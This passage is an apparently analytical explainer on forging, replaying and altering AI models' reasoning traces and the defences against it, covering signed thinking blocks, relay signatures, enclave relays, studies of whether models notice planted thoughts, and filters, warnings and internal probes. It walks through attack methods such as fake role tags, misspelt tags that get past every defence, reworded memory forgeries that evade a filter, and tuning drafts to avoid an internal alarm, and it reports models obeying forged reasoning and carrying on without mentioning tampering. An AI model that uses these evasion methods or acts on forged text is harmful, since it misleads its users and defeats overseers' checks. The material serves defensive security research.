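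Dropping a block does not undo the edit. If someone has inserted a false approval into an earlier message, the model loses its own reasoning but still reads the approval. Returning an error is therefore the safer setting for a company worried about tampering.

Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation, because editing the messages before a block could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because the company sees the most distillation from new accounts. The separate rule that a block works only in the account that produced it, or a linked one, does not cover Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

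A company with an older account therefore gets neither protection on those two models. Limiting them to newer accounts makes sense against distillers, who keep opening new accounts, but the victim of a planted block may have had its account for years. The attacks by Panfilov and colleagues had already stopped working in August, so Anthropic may have other checks that it does not describe.

The rules about models are also meant to prevent distillation. According to Anthropic's release notes, a conversation that moves to Fable 5.2 keeps reasoning from other models, including Haiku 5.5, but one that moves away loses Fable 5.2's reasoning. A weaker model therefore cannot print a stronger model's trace. But a stronger model can still act on reasoning that a weaker one wrote, so only the history and account checks can stop an attacker from planting such a block.

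Some honest customers also have to change their applications. Anthropic expects the most common reason to be client-side compaction, in which the client replaces old turns with a summary. This changes the history before every block that remains. Anthropic offers its own compaction feature instead, which can summarise older turns while keeping recent ones word for word.

A router may also switch models without a request from the customer's code, for example after a refusal. If the new model cannot read a block, Anthropic's API ignores the block for that request and returns no error. The client should keep sending the full history, because the original model can use its reasoning again if the conversation returns to it.

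A bug in Claude Code repeatedly dropped thinking blocks, and Anthropic's engineers found that Claude carried on with less and less memory of why it was doing things. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The engineers also believe the bug used up customers' allowances faster, because the API could no longer reuse cached text.

### A chain that survives shortening

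Panfilov and colleagues propose a more flexible design because they argue that tying each block to the full history would prevent users from branching a conversation, shortening it or continuing it on a cheaper model. With the hash defined above, however, only shortening causes a problem. A branch keeps the messages before the point where it splits off, and switching models doesn't change the history.

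Their design links each block to the one before it. In slightly simplified notation, the associated data of block n + 1 contains

a_{n+1} = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(r_n ‖ salt_2) ‖ salt_1)

Here r_n is the reasoning in block n, and ‖ means the server joins the items end to end. The salts are extra values that make it harder to guess the reasoning from its hash. In the example, B3 contains a fingerprint of the reasoning in B2. If someone swaps B1 and B2, B3 follows the wrong block and the check fails.

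As written, the formula covers the previous reasoning but not the messages or tool results in between, so someone could change the contract's text without breaking the chain. It also leaves out the model, so an attacker could still replay an entire session, in order, to a weaker model. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this second gap but note that the attacker would need the complete session, not just one block. They separately suggest that providers could reject blocks from any other model.

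Deleting a block would break its link to the next one, so the researchers recommend a Merkle tree. The server hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. In a tree of eight blocks, three other hashes are enough to prove that a block belongs under the root. The provider keeps the root, so it can check the order of the remaining blocks after the client has removed old turns. For an unbroken run of blocks, it can also check that none is missing. The provider must store at least one hash per session, so the API is no longer completely stateless.

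One of the proposal's goals is that the server never accepts the same block twice. This does not fit a stateless API, where an honest client returns each block with every request.

New tags cannot protect old blocks that are already public. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retiring the old keys, which would make these blocks useless to everyone, including customers who want to resume a paused task. They suggest a transition period in which customers can prove that a session was theirs and have its blocks reissued. Attackers could presumably still replay old blocks until that period ended.

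### Storing, revoking or deleting the trace

Panfilov and colleagues believe that a provider can rule out replay by storing the traces itself and giving the client only random identifiers. But an identifier can end up in a public log, so the server still has to check that the person using it owns the trace and is using it in the right conversation. The server can store the owner and the conversation in the same record as the trace.

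At roughly four bytes per token, storing a million traces of 10,000 tokens each would take only about 40 gigabytes. It is harder to run a database that every server can reach and that deletes data on time. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain cannot use this option, because OpenAI's API treats their storage setting as off even if a request turns it on.

Revocation lets a provider disable a block after it notices misuse, such as the same block appearing in many unrelated sessions. The provider needs a way to identify individual blocks, because revoking a global key would disable every customer's reasoning. Anthropic already does something similar at the account level. On several recent models, its API may ignore blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing. Revocation cannot help the first victim, who receives the block before anyone notices the attack.

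A provider that deletes the reasoning after each turn still needs a tag, because an agent's turn can include dozens of tool calls and the trace has to be passed from one call to the next. Deleting the reasoning after every call would probably cause the problems that Claude Code's users reported.

| Design | What the provider stores | Shortening the history | Switching models | Automatic rerouting |
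|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account in the tag | Nothing | No effect | No effect | The model loses its reasoning if the router uses an unlinked account |
| Model in the tag | Nothing | No effect | The new model cannot use the old reasoning | Same loss whenever the router changes the model |
| Hash of the full history | Nothing | Later blocks become invalid | No effect | No effect unless the router edits messages |
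| Chain with a Merkle root | A few hashes per session | Remaining blocks stay valid | No effect | The new server needs the root |
| Traces on the server | Every trace | The provider can do it | The provider decides which models may read a trace | Works only within one provider |
| Revocation | A list of revoked blocks | No effect | No effect | Every server needs the current list |
| Deletion after each turn | Nothing | No effect | The new model starts without the old reasoning | Same as for switching models |

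### Responses that the provider signs

The history hash does not protect a tool call from a relay, because the call comes after the reasoning that led to it. If a relay changes the call, the model's next block is tied to a history that contains the altered call.

Luo and colleagues designed a system called sign-c to close this gap. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. A program in front of the model signs

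b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

where s is the session, t the turn and q the request. The term c stands for the parts of the response that determine what the agent does, namely its tool calls and the stated reason why the model stopped. The function κ puts these parts in a standard form, so the signature remains valid if an honest relay reorders fields or changes the spacing.

A second program, next to the agent, recomputes b from what it received and passes the tool call on only if b matches the signature. A relay cannot reuse an old response, because the session and turn would be wrong. Removing the signature would not work either, because the program already has a list of the providers that sign. The customer must get this list and the public key through a channel that the relay does not control.

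The signature does not cover the answer's text or the reasoning. The agent's program also signs outgoing requests, but κ keeps only the tool calls and the stop reason, so a relay could still rewrite a plain-text trace on its way back to the provider. To protect the reasoning, a customer has to add an optional layer that encrypts and authenticates the whole message body between the two programs. The relay can then read only what it needs for routing, such as the model's name.

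In tests, sign-c rejected all 353 altered responses to APPS programming problems and all 58 altered Django fixes. It accepted all 694 unaltered responses from AgentDojo. Signing, checking and encryption together added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167%, to model calls that took about 17.8 seconds.

The tests of harmless changes covered only reordered fields and altered spacing, on one relay program. Relays that reassemble streamed responses or convert between providers' formats might still cause false alarms. The researchers also ran the signing program themselves, but in practice the provider would have to run it. Luo and colleagues found that providers attach no such signatures to their responses.

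### Relays that run in protected hardware

Xie and colleagues avoid the need for the provider's help. Their relay, AEGIS, handles readable traffic only inside an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. The software that chooses accounts and counts tokens stays outside. A session works as follows:

1. A program on the customer's machine asks the enclave for an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that contains a hash of the code it is running.
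2. The program compares this hash with that of code the customer has already inspected and built.
3. If they match, it sends the request over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. The enclave forwards the message body byte for byte to a provider on a fixed list, and returns the response unchanged.

The body includes the reasoning, so AEGIS protects both plain-text and encrypted traces in both directions. The researchers tested four attacks: rewriting tool calls, swapping software package names, tampering only after a trigger, and searching the traffic for secrets. All four worked on an ordinary relay, but none worked on AEGIS.

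For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay without the enclave added 3.7, so the protection added about 2 milliseconds, plus 12 milliseconds to open each session. The delay grew with request size, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Long agent sessions are affected most, because the client resends a growing history each time, but the delay is still short compared with a typical model call.

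The customer has to trust the hardware and the inspection of the code. The part that handles readable traffic has only 851 lines of code, so that inspecting it is practical. When the researchers planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages and choose which account to use with the provider. If the operator spread a conversation over unlinked accounts, a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 would lose its earlier reasoning.

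| Method | Protects tool calls from the relay | Protects answer text | Protects reasoning | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted block with a history hash | No | No | Yes | Provider |
| sign-c, signature only | Yes | No | No | Provider and customer |
| sign-c with encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Provider and customer |
| AEGIS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Relay operator and customer |

A relay operator who intends to tamper with traffic has no reason to install AEGIS, so customers benefit only if they refuse to use relays without it.

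### Authentic reasoning can still be unsound

Suppose nobody interferes with the traffic, but the supplier has hidden a passage in the contract that leads the model to plan to send out a price list. The server computes the tag from this plan and from a history that includes the passage, so everything matches on the next request. With sign-c, the agent's program confirms that the model issued the command to send the file, and AEGIS would deliver that command unchanged. Xie and colleagues state that AEGIS is not meant to stop models that issue malicious tool calls on their own.

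A trace is authentic if the model wrote it and nobody has altered it, and sound if its facts are true, its steps follow and its plan serves the user. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes Claude's signature field as a way to verify that Claude generated the thinking block, which is a check of authenticity only. A trace can be sound without being authentic. If a developer corrected a mistake in the model's arithmetic, the reasoning would improve but the trace would fail the check.

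A history hash can still make this kind of attack easier to discover. When Panfilov and colleagues planted their blocks, the malicious instruction stayed behind in the original conversation. With a history hash, the attacker has to leave the instruction in the history, because removing it makes the block invalid. This gives a person or a scanning program some readable text to find.

The hash also helps with cleaning up after an attack. Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text from a conversation to delete every thinking block after the point where the text first appeared. If they forget and the model runs the history check, the check fails because those blocks depend on the deleted text. The check does not flag answers, files and memory notes that the agent wrote under the same influence, so developers have to find those themselves.

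## Can a model tell that its trace was altered?

A model can sometimes tell that its trace was altered if someone asks it. Models almost never mention an alteration unprompted, and open-weight models do little better than guessing even after a warning. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in one study, though the format of the test probably revealed some of the alterations.

A model's ability to detect tampering matters most when no authentication tag protects the trace, such as when a client sends reasoning back in plain text. If a relay changed the recipient in the office agent's notes, the agent itself might be the last safeguard before the email went out.

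### Noticing, answering and resisting

The office agent could react to the altered note in three useful ways. It could stop and tell the employee that someone had edited its notes. It could say nothing unless the employee asked whether the notes were its own, and then answer correctly. Or it could reread the original request and email purchasing after all, without realising that anyone had interfered.

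Researchers call the second ability detection and the third resistance. A model can have either without the other. Von Recum and colleagues observed recoveries that were a kind of resistance, since the models doubted a step but not who wrote it. Hao and colleagues measured models' failure to admit a planted thought's influence, but that failure doesn't prove that a model never noticed the thought.

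### Edited solutions to exam questions

In an informal 2025 study, Cywiński and colleagues edited the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged an edit, but did so more often if it contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) built on this work by testing detection in four open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B.

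Napa and colleagues used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 200 questions from the broader MMLU-Pro and the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They altered a random half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one condition, the model received a complete trace and then judged whether it had been altered. In the other, it received the first half of a trace, finished the reasoning itself and was supposed to point out any changes as it went.

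Without a warning, the models did no better than chance, so in all the main tests the researchers told them that someone had access to their chain of thought and might have modified it. In a separate test, the researchers altered every trace, told the model what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was.

| Edit | Could the models tell that there was an edit? | Could they find it? (MMLU-Pro) |
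|---|---|---|
| One irrelevant sentence inserted | More often than with other edits | 42.5% to 89.5% of cases |
| One step deleted | Not tested | Under 10% |
| One step paraphrased | Not tested | Under 10% |
| Second half deleted | Mostly no clear improvement on chance on GPQA and MMLU-Pro | Not tested |
| First half paraphrased | Close to chance, sometimes below it | Not tested |
| Text replaced with another model's reasoning on the same question | Close to chance, sometimes below it | Not tested |

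Accuracy was modestly above 50% overall, and many results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Accuracy tended to be higher on AIME, but with 30 problems the margin of error is about 18 points.

The irrelevant sentence was always the same remark about the Amazon rainforest, which is easy to spot in a geometry proof. When the researchers replaced it with a relevant sentence that did not follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below 50%. A model that always answered "not modified" would score 50%, so the models must have flagged intact traces more often than altered ones, or given no verdict in some runs. The lower figure is the better guide to a real attack, because an attacker would also write something relevant.

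The few successes with subtler edits relied on clues in the text. Kimi K2.5 found a missing step because the trace went from answer option G straight to option I. It found a paraphrase because all the other options began with "This means". In both published cases where Qwen recognised a replaced trace, the letters of the answer options did not match the reasoning. Most edits to an agent's notes would not leave such clues.

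### Does a model know its own reasoning?

Napa and colleagues repeated the test with traces from other models, and told each model that the trace was not its own. On MMLU-Pro, no model recognised edits significantly better in its own traces than in those of other models, and gpt-oss and Kimi did slightly worse on their own. The researchers conclude that the models were noticing odd reasoning in general and had no special knowledge of their own reasoning.

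With 200 questions per condition, the comparison could easily miss an advantage of less than about 10 points. It also measures how well a model detects an edit, not whether it can identify who wrote the text. The test that replaced the original reasoning with another model's comes closer to measuring that, and the models mostly failed it too.

### Planted preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured detection and resistance separately. They wanted text that contradicted a model's view without being harmful, since a model might reject harmful text whoever wrote it. They wrote 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and asked each model every question in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

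The researchers then planted text in a thinking section, in roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or in an earlier answer in the conversation. The text usually stopped mid-sentence so that the model had to continue it. In the main tests, the planted text was an argument for the option the model did not prefer.

A separate model judged whether the final answer still followed the planted text. If it didn't, the attempt counted as resistance. The researchers then asked the tested model whether all its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

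Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on altered thinking and resisted in 48.6% of cases. It never denied having written its own text.

### What 67.6% means

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of altered traces that the model flags and the share of intact traces that it leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [detection rate + (1 − false alarm rate)]

Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% but missed nearly two in three altered traces. The score is the average of two rates: the share of altered traces flagged and the share of unaltered traces correctly accepted. A model that flags 35% of altered traces and raises no false alarms therefore scores ½ × (35% + 100%) = 67.5%. A model that always answered "me" would score 50%.

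Balanced accuracy is useful because ordinary accuracy depends on the share of traces that are altered. If one trace in 1,000 is altered, a model that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

### Detection without resistance, and the reverse

Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Where the planted text was | Flagged when asked | Flagged, but followed anyway | Resisted, but not flagged |
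|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking section | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance depended on different features of the text. Opus 4.5's odds of resisting planted text were about 32 times as high when the text argued against its preference as when it argued for it, but its odds of detecting the text were only 1.7 times as high. When another model rewrote the planted text and kept its argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold, while resistance hardly changed.

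Resistance may therefore have little to do with recognising tampering. Opus 4.5 may just have returned to an opinion it held firmly. It was easier to sway on questions where its preference was less consistent, but it was no more or less likely to flag the text on those questions. When it resisted, it most often changed direction with a phrase like "actually" or "on reflection", and in about 40% of cases it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the planted view.

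The gap was wider on a second set of 331 questions, about ethics and about statements such as a wish for more power. Resistance to altered thinking rose to 86.8%, while balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to chance. Opus 4.5's responses attributed the planted view to a loaded question or described it as the model's own mistake, and almost never attributed the text to someone else.

In the short run, resistance helps the employee more than detection does, because the email goes to the right address. But if the model corrects itself silently, the company doesn't learn that a relay is altering its traffic, and the attacker can try again with a more persuasive note.

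### How much did the test give away?

Anthropic did not allow outsiders to prefill Claude's real reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put an imitation thinking section in the visible answer. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a section in response to a casual question. When the researchers let it explain its verdicts, 97% of its explanations for altered thinking cited an odd structure, mainly the visible thinking tag. A thought planted in the real reasoning section would not have this flaw.

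The tag may not be the whole explanation. Models' accounts of their own decisions are unreliable, and in the examples the researchers print, Opus 4.5's unaltered answers also contain a visible thinking section. If all the unaltered answers did, the tag alone could not have distinguished them from the altered ones.

Style was the other main clue, and an attacker can imitate it. When the researchers showed whoever wrote the planted text five of the target's genuine answers, Opus 4.5's detection of altered thinking fell from about a third to 6%, and its detection for the other two positions fell to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection of altered thinking fell from 89% to 4%. An attacker who copies a model's reasoning from another session, as Illendula and colleagues did, would match its style even more closely.

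Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered thinking with the strongest prompt, which named the possible attack, as the standard prompt did, but also let the model reason before answering. A vaguer question, which asked only whether the model had written every word, lowered detection.

A warning at the start of the conversation also helped, raising detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. But with the warning, Opus 4.5 abandoned its own earlier answer in 12% of unaltered cases, compared with 1% without it. Warnings also had mixed results in the small study by Cui and colleagues.

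### Long agent sessions

Results from agents are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as stealing a model's weights, and presented the agent's actions as the model's own. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts. The study had no genuine transcripts of the same kind for comparison, so the model may have been rejecting the behaviour rather than recognising that it hadn't written the transcripts.

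The researchers therefore also used harmless sessions that the models had really produced, and asked each model to tell its own sessions from those of other models. No model could do this reliably across all the tasks. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming tasks and 52% on ordinary chats. Letting it reason first, which had helped a lot with the trivial preferences, lowered its balanced accuracy on programming tasks to 52%.

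Two features of the transcripts distorted the results:

- The test software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. The tags did not appear in the transcript viewer, but the models could read them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it had not written the text. Their removal changed its attribution rate on chats from 34% to 10%.
- Some models were more likely to claim a session that had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

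Odd tags or a session that is going badly can make a model look better or worse at recognising its own work than it is. A relay would avoid both clues if it left no odd tags and edited a session that was going well.

### Why a model may answer correctly but never volunteer

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant message in each of 198 conversations with text from another source, and tested 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at rating which messages were suspicious, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers asked the models only to continue helping, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

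In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, researchers replaced a reply with an unrelated passage about the programming tool LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked to rate it, but when asked only to continue the conversation, it did so without mentioning the passage.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) offer a possible explanation in *From Simulation to Enaction*, which is that the model may not check for tampering until someone asks. They told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. As a model reads, it stores internal results for each token and uses them later. After the model had finished an answer about, for example, a food of its own choice, the researchers replaced the stored results for the question with those for a different question, about haggis.

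The answer was unchanged, but the model now reported a prefill that had never happened. The researchers produced this false alarm on all eight topics they tried. They could also hide a real prefill by making the stored question match it. On five topics, the model's probability of reporting the prefill had been between 56% and 99%. After the change, it fell below 1% on four of them and to 16% on the fifth.

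The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. So the model must have compared the question with the answer when it had to give its verdict.

A model can also recognise its own text without saying so. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that each of five models was more certain about the next token when reading its own text than when reading another model's. A prefill on an unexpected topic made the instruction-trained Llama less certain, but Llama's verdict did not depend on the internal signals of surprise that affect this certainty. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers applied only the part of the swap that lay along those signals, and it changed when they applied the rest.

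This could help explain why Napa and colleagues found no advantage for a model's own traces. A model may react differently to its own text but be unable to use that difference in a report. The evidence is limited, though, because Llama-3.1-70B is an old model and the test used short answers on a handful of topics, not long reasoning traces. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a defence against prefills could be based on the internal signal, which only someone with access to the model's internals could read.

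### Why the two detection studies differ

Napa and colleagues see strong evidence against this kind of self-awareness, while Wang and colleagues call prefill awareness "substantial" in frontier models. Much of the disagreement comes from testing different models. The open-weight models that Wang and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, hardly ever flagged planted text in the standard test. The high scores came mainly from Claude models, which Napa and colleagues could not test because their method required editing a model's real reasoning.

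The tasks also differed. A planted preference contradicts an opinion the model holds firmly, so the final answer may visibly clash with the thinking before it, but a paraphrased or shortened solution to an exam question creates no such contradiction. Napa and colleagues' models also had to search a whole trace for what might be one changed step, whereas Wang and colleagues planted a few sentences at the start.

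The visible thinking tag made Wang and colleagues' test easier, but their standard question made it harder by allowing no reasoning. Napa and colleagues warned their models beforehand, so a lack of prompting cannot be the only reason those models did poorly.

Together, the two studies suggest that some Claude models can often recognise planted text when it is out of character and someone asks the right question. Neither study shows that any model can reliably recognise a small, relevant edit in its real reasoning. Outsiders cannot easily repeat Wang and colleagues' main test on Anthropic's current models because those models reject prefills.

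### When almost every trace is genuine

Suppose a company asks its model whether each trace was altered, and one trace in 1,000 was. The model detects 95% of altered traces and wrongly flags 5% of intact ones. Of 100,000 traces, 100 are altered and 99,900 are intact. The model correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so only about one in 54 of its flags is correct.

In general, if a share p of traces is altered, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the chance that a flagged trace is really altered is

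P(altered | flagged) = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

| Share of traces altered | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 5% | 68% |

Even catching every altered trace would barely help, because nearly all the alarms come from intact traces. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate must fall to about the share of traces that are altered.

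Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, the ideal result by this standard, but a few hundred traces are too few to establish a rate that low. If the researchers checked one intact answer for each of the 652 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, with 35% detection, only about one alarm in 18 would be real. The prompt that raised detection to 95% gave a balanced accuracy of 96%, which implies a false alarm rate of roughly 3%.

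False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because they write so many traces. If the office agent checks 50 stretches of reasoning during a long job, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of jobs where nothing is wrong will have at least one. Employees would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The same question is much more useful where tampering is more likely. Someone about to resume a stranger's session log might reasonably suspect that one such log in ten has been altered, and two alarms in three would then be real. A company could also let an alarm trigger a simple second check, such as comparing the trace with a copy it saved when the response arrived. This would catch later changes, but not any that a relay made before the response arrived.

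## Which defences work against forged reasoning in ordinary text?

No defence in published tests reliably keeps forged reasoning from misleading a model. Filters, warnings and training help on some models, though researchers have tested several of them only against related attacks. Limiting what the agent can do is the most dependable protection, because software can enforce a limit even if the forgery misleads the model.

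### Removing typed tags

Software can first stop a forged passage when it adds the supplier's contract to the context. A program called a tokenizer turns the text into numbered tokens and reserves some numbers for role tags. If someone types a tag's characters into the contract, the tokenizer may give them the same number as a genuine tag. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, found this weakness in all 256 tokenizers they examined, all from widely downloaded open-weight models.

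The usual remedy is a setting that encodes typed tags as ordinary characters, but it left 56.6% of the tokenizers open to forgery. It covers only the tags that a model's developer has marked as special, and many developers had not marked the thinking and tool-call tags, which are the ones someone forging reasoning would want.

Yang, Jang and Lim compared their own method with three filters, which delete typed tags, replace them with a placeholder, or swap their letters for lookalikes. Their method, nameless tokenization, leaves the text unchanged but prevents the tokenizer from converting any of it into a reserved number. They added the same command to the user's message after different kinds of forged tags and counted how often the model obeyed. The table shows averages over five open-weight models, except for the fake tool result, which applied to only two.

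| Attack | No defence | Delete | Placeholder | Lookalike letters | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command without tags | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Misspelt tags | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Fake user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Fake system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Fake tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

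Misspelt tags got past every defence. Fake system turns worked more often with each defence than without one, probably because each defence left the command inside the user's turn, where instructions normally appear.

Filters also damage legitimate text that contains tags, such as a software log an employee asks the agent to inspect. On questions about such text, the models were right 2.2% of the time with deletion, 8.5% with no defence and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. The score with no defence was low partly because copying a real tag can end the model's turn.

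The earlier agent studies did not establish whether typed tags work as special tokens or as ordinary characters. Zhan, Song and colleagues (*Same Bytes, Different Authority*, 2026) tested this by placing text inside a tool result that imitated a new system turn calling a harmful tool, and encoding the same characters both ways.

| Model | Success with special tokens | Success with ordinary characters |
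|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% |

Special tokens accounted for most of the attack's success on three of the four models. Qwen3-8B seems to have used its reasoning to infer from the text alone that a new turn had begun. Suppressing that reasoning reduced the success rate of the attack with ordinary characters to 35.8%.

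Fixing the tokenizer helps most when the model already resists the plain command. In the first table, nameless tokenization lowered the success of fake user turns on the same Llama model only from 100.0% to 99.7%, which seems to conflict with the results above. But in that test, Llama obeyed the command 63.5% of the time even without tags. When Yang, Jang and Lim added a sentence to the instructions saying that the user's message was only data, the bare command worked 4.1% of the time. Fake user turns then worked 98.3% of the time with special tokens and 50.0% without them.

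An attacker can also adapt. Zhan and colleagues searched through more than 100 alternative spellings for each model. The best spelling brought the success rate to within 2 to 12 points of the rate with no defence. On three models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens that the model represents much like the special ones.

Both studies tested fake turns and tool results, not forged reasoning. The best evidence on forged reasoning still comes from Illendula and colleagues. In their tests, leaving out the thinking tags made attacks on MiniMax-M2.5 succeed less often but did not stop them all, and it made trace-only leaks more common on another model. Encoding typed tags as ordinary text takes little effort and is worth doing, but the forged passage will still reach the model.

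### Filtering text that reads like reasoning

Because the attacks work without tags, Illendula and colleagues suggest training a classifier to flag outside text written in the style of the deployed model's reasoning. They did not build such a classifier, and nobody appears to have published a test of one.

The nearest evidence comes from *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), which studied FARMA, an attack that adds notes to an agent's memory claiming that a required safety check has already taken place. FARMA's developers had proposed a filter, SENTINEL, which looks for suspicious phrases, numerical claims and typical openings. It stopped all the original forgeries. But after Rahman and Kim reworded them, the forgeries worked on GPT-4o in 300 of 300 runs with the filter and 295 of 300 without it. A language model told what the filter looked for could produce a working forgery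 in its first batch of notes.

The filter also discarded genuine notes, because a true record that a check took place uses much the same words as a false one. The agents lost a third of their legitimate shortcuts in the main test and half in another.

Forgeries would in some respects be easier for a classifier to detect in documents. Contracts rarely contain anything like a model's thinking, so the classifier should mistake fewer genuine passages for forgeries. An attacker who rewords a forgery to avoid detection may also weaken it, since CoT Forgery seldom worked without the style of a model's thinking. However, a style classifier would probably miss the reworded memory notes, which were plain statements, for example that a source had been processed before.

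Some harmless documents also read like reasoning, such as logs of agent sessions, planning notes and tutorials about AI, so a classifier could flag them by mistake. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) raises a similar concern about classifiers that search tool calls for leaked reasoning, because legitimate planning tools also receive reasoning as input. A company that builds a classifier would need to measure false alarms on its own documents before using it.

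### Warning the model

The researchers who developed CoT Forgery later warned three models to look out for manipulative user messages, especially imitation reasoning, and repeated the attack on the harmful requests in ClearHarm. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b, fell from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b, and fell from 88% to 83% on o4-mini. ClearHarm has only 179 requests, so the five-point drops could be largely due to chance. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to recognise the forgery.

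This result may reflect the models as much as the warnings. In the tests by Yang, Jang and Lim, gpt-oss-20b also ignored the sentence saying that the user's message was only data, obeying a plain command 98% of the time without the sentence and 99% with it. Gemma-4-31B obeyed the plain command 58.1% of the time without the sentence and never with it. With the sentence in place, misspelt tags worked on Gemma only 2.0% of the time. Nobody appears to have tested a warning against forged reasoning on a model that heeds warnings this well.

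Warning a model about planted text takes almost no effort, but it can make the model reject its own work. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, abandoned more of its genuine answers after such a warning.

### Raising an alarm from inside the model

An operator with access to a model's hidden states could use the role probes described earlier to check for forged reasoning before the model writes anything. If text under a tool tag has high CoTness, the software could hold the document back. Ye and colleagues leave this idea as an open question.

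Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work at a security company, tested a related alarm in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They adapted five internal signals to detect commands hidden in outside text, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless documents for each of two open-weight models. They scored each signal separately on attacks the model obeyed and attacks it resisted. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen attack produces a stronger signal than a randomly chosen harmless document, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

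| Signal | What it measures | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, resisted | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the real task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | How much the text resembles system instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
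| PIShield | Whether the input contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks, possibly because an obvious injection sets off a strong signal but is also easy for the model to reject. The other three signals were better at detecting successful attacks, which matter more to a company. Reporting only an overall score would hide this difference.

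Even a good score can leave an alarm with a low detection rate once the operator limits false alarms. Suppose the signals for attacks and for harmless documents each follow a bell curve of the same width. With a false alarm rate f, the alarm then detects this share of attacks:

detection rate = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(score) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At a 1% false alarm rate, Attention Tracker would detect about 49% of the successful attacks on Qwen3.6, and the role probe about 15%. These are rough estimates because the real curves may have different shapes.

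The study does not show how well a CoTness alarm would detect forged reasoning, because its role probe measured Systemness, not CoTness, and the attacks were mostly explicit commands. The attacker in the study also could not see the signals, whereas someone attacking an open-weight model could run a copy, measure the CoTness of each draft and keep one that worked without setting off the alarm.

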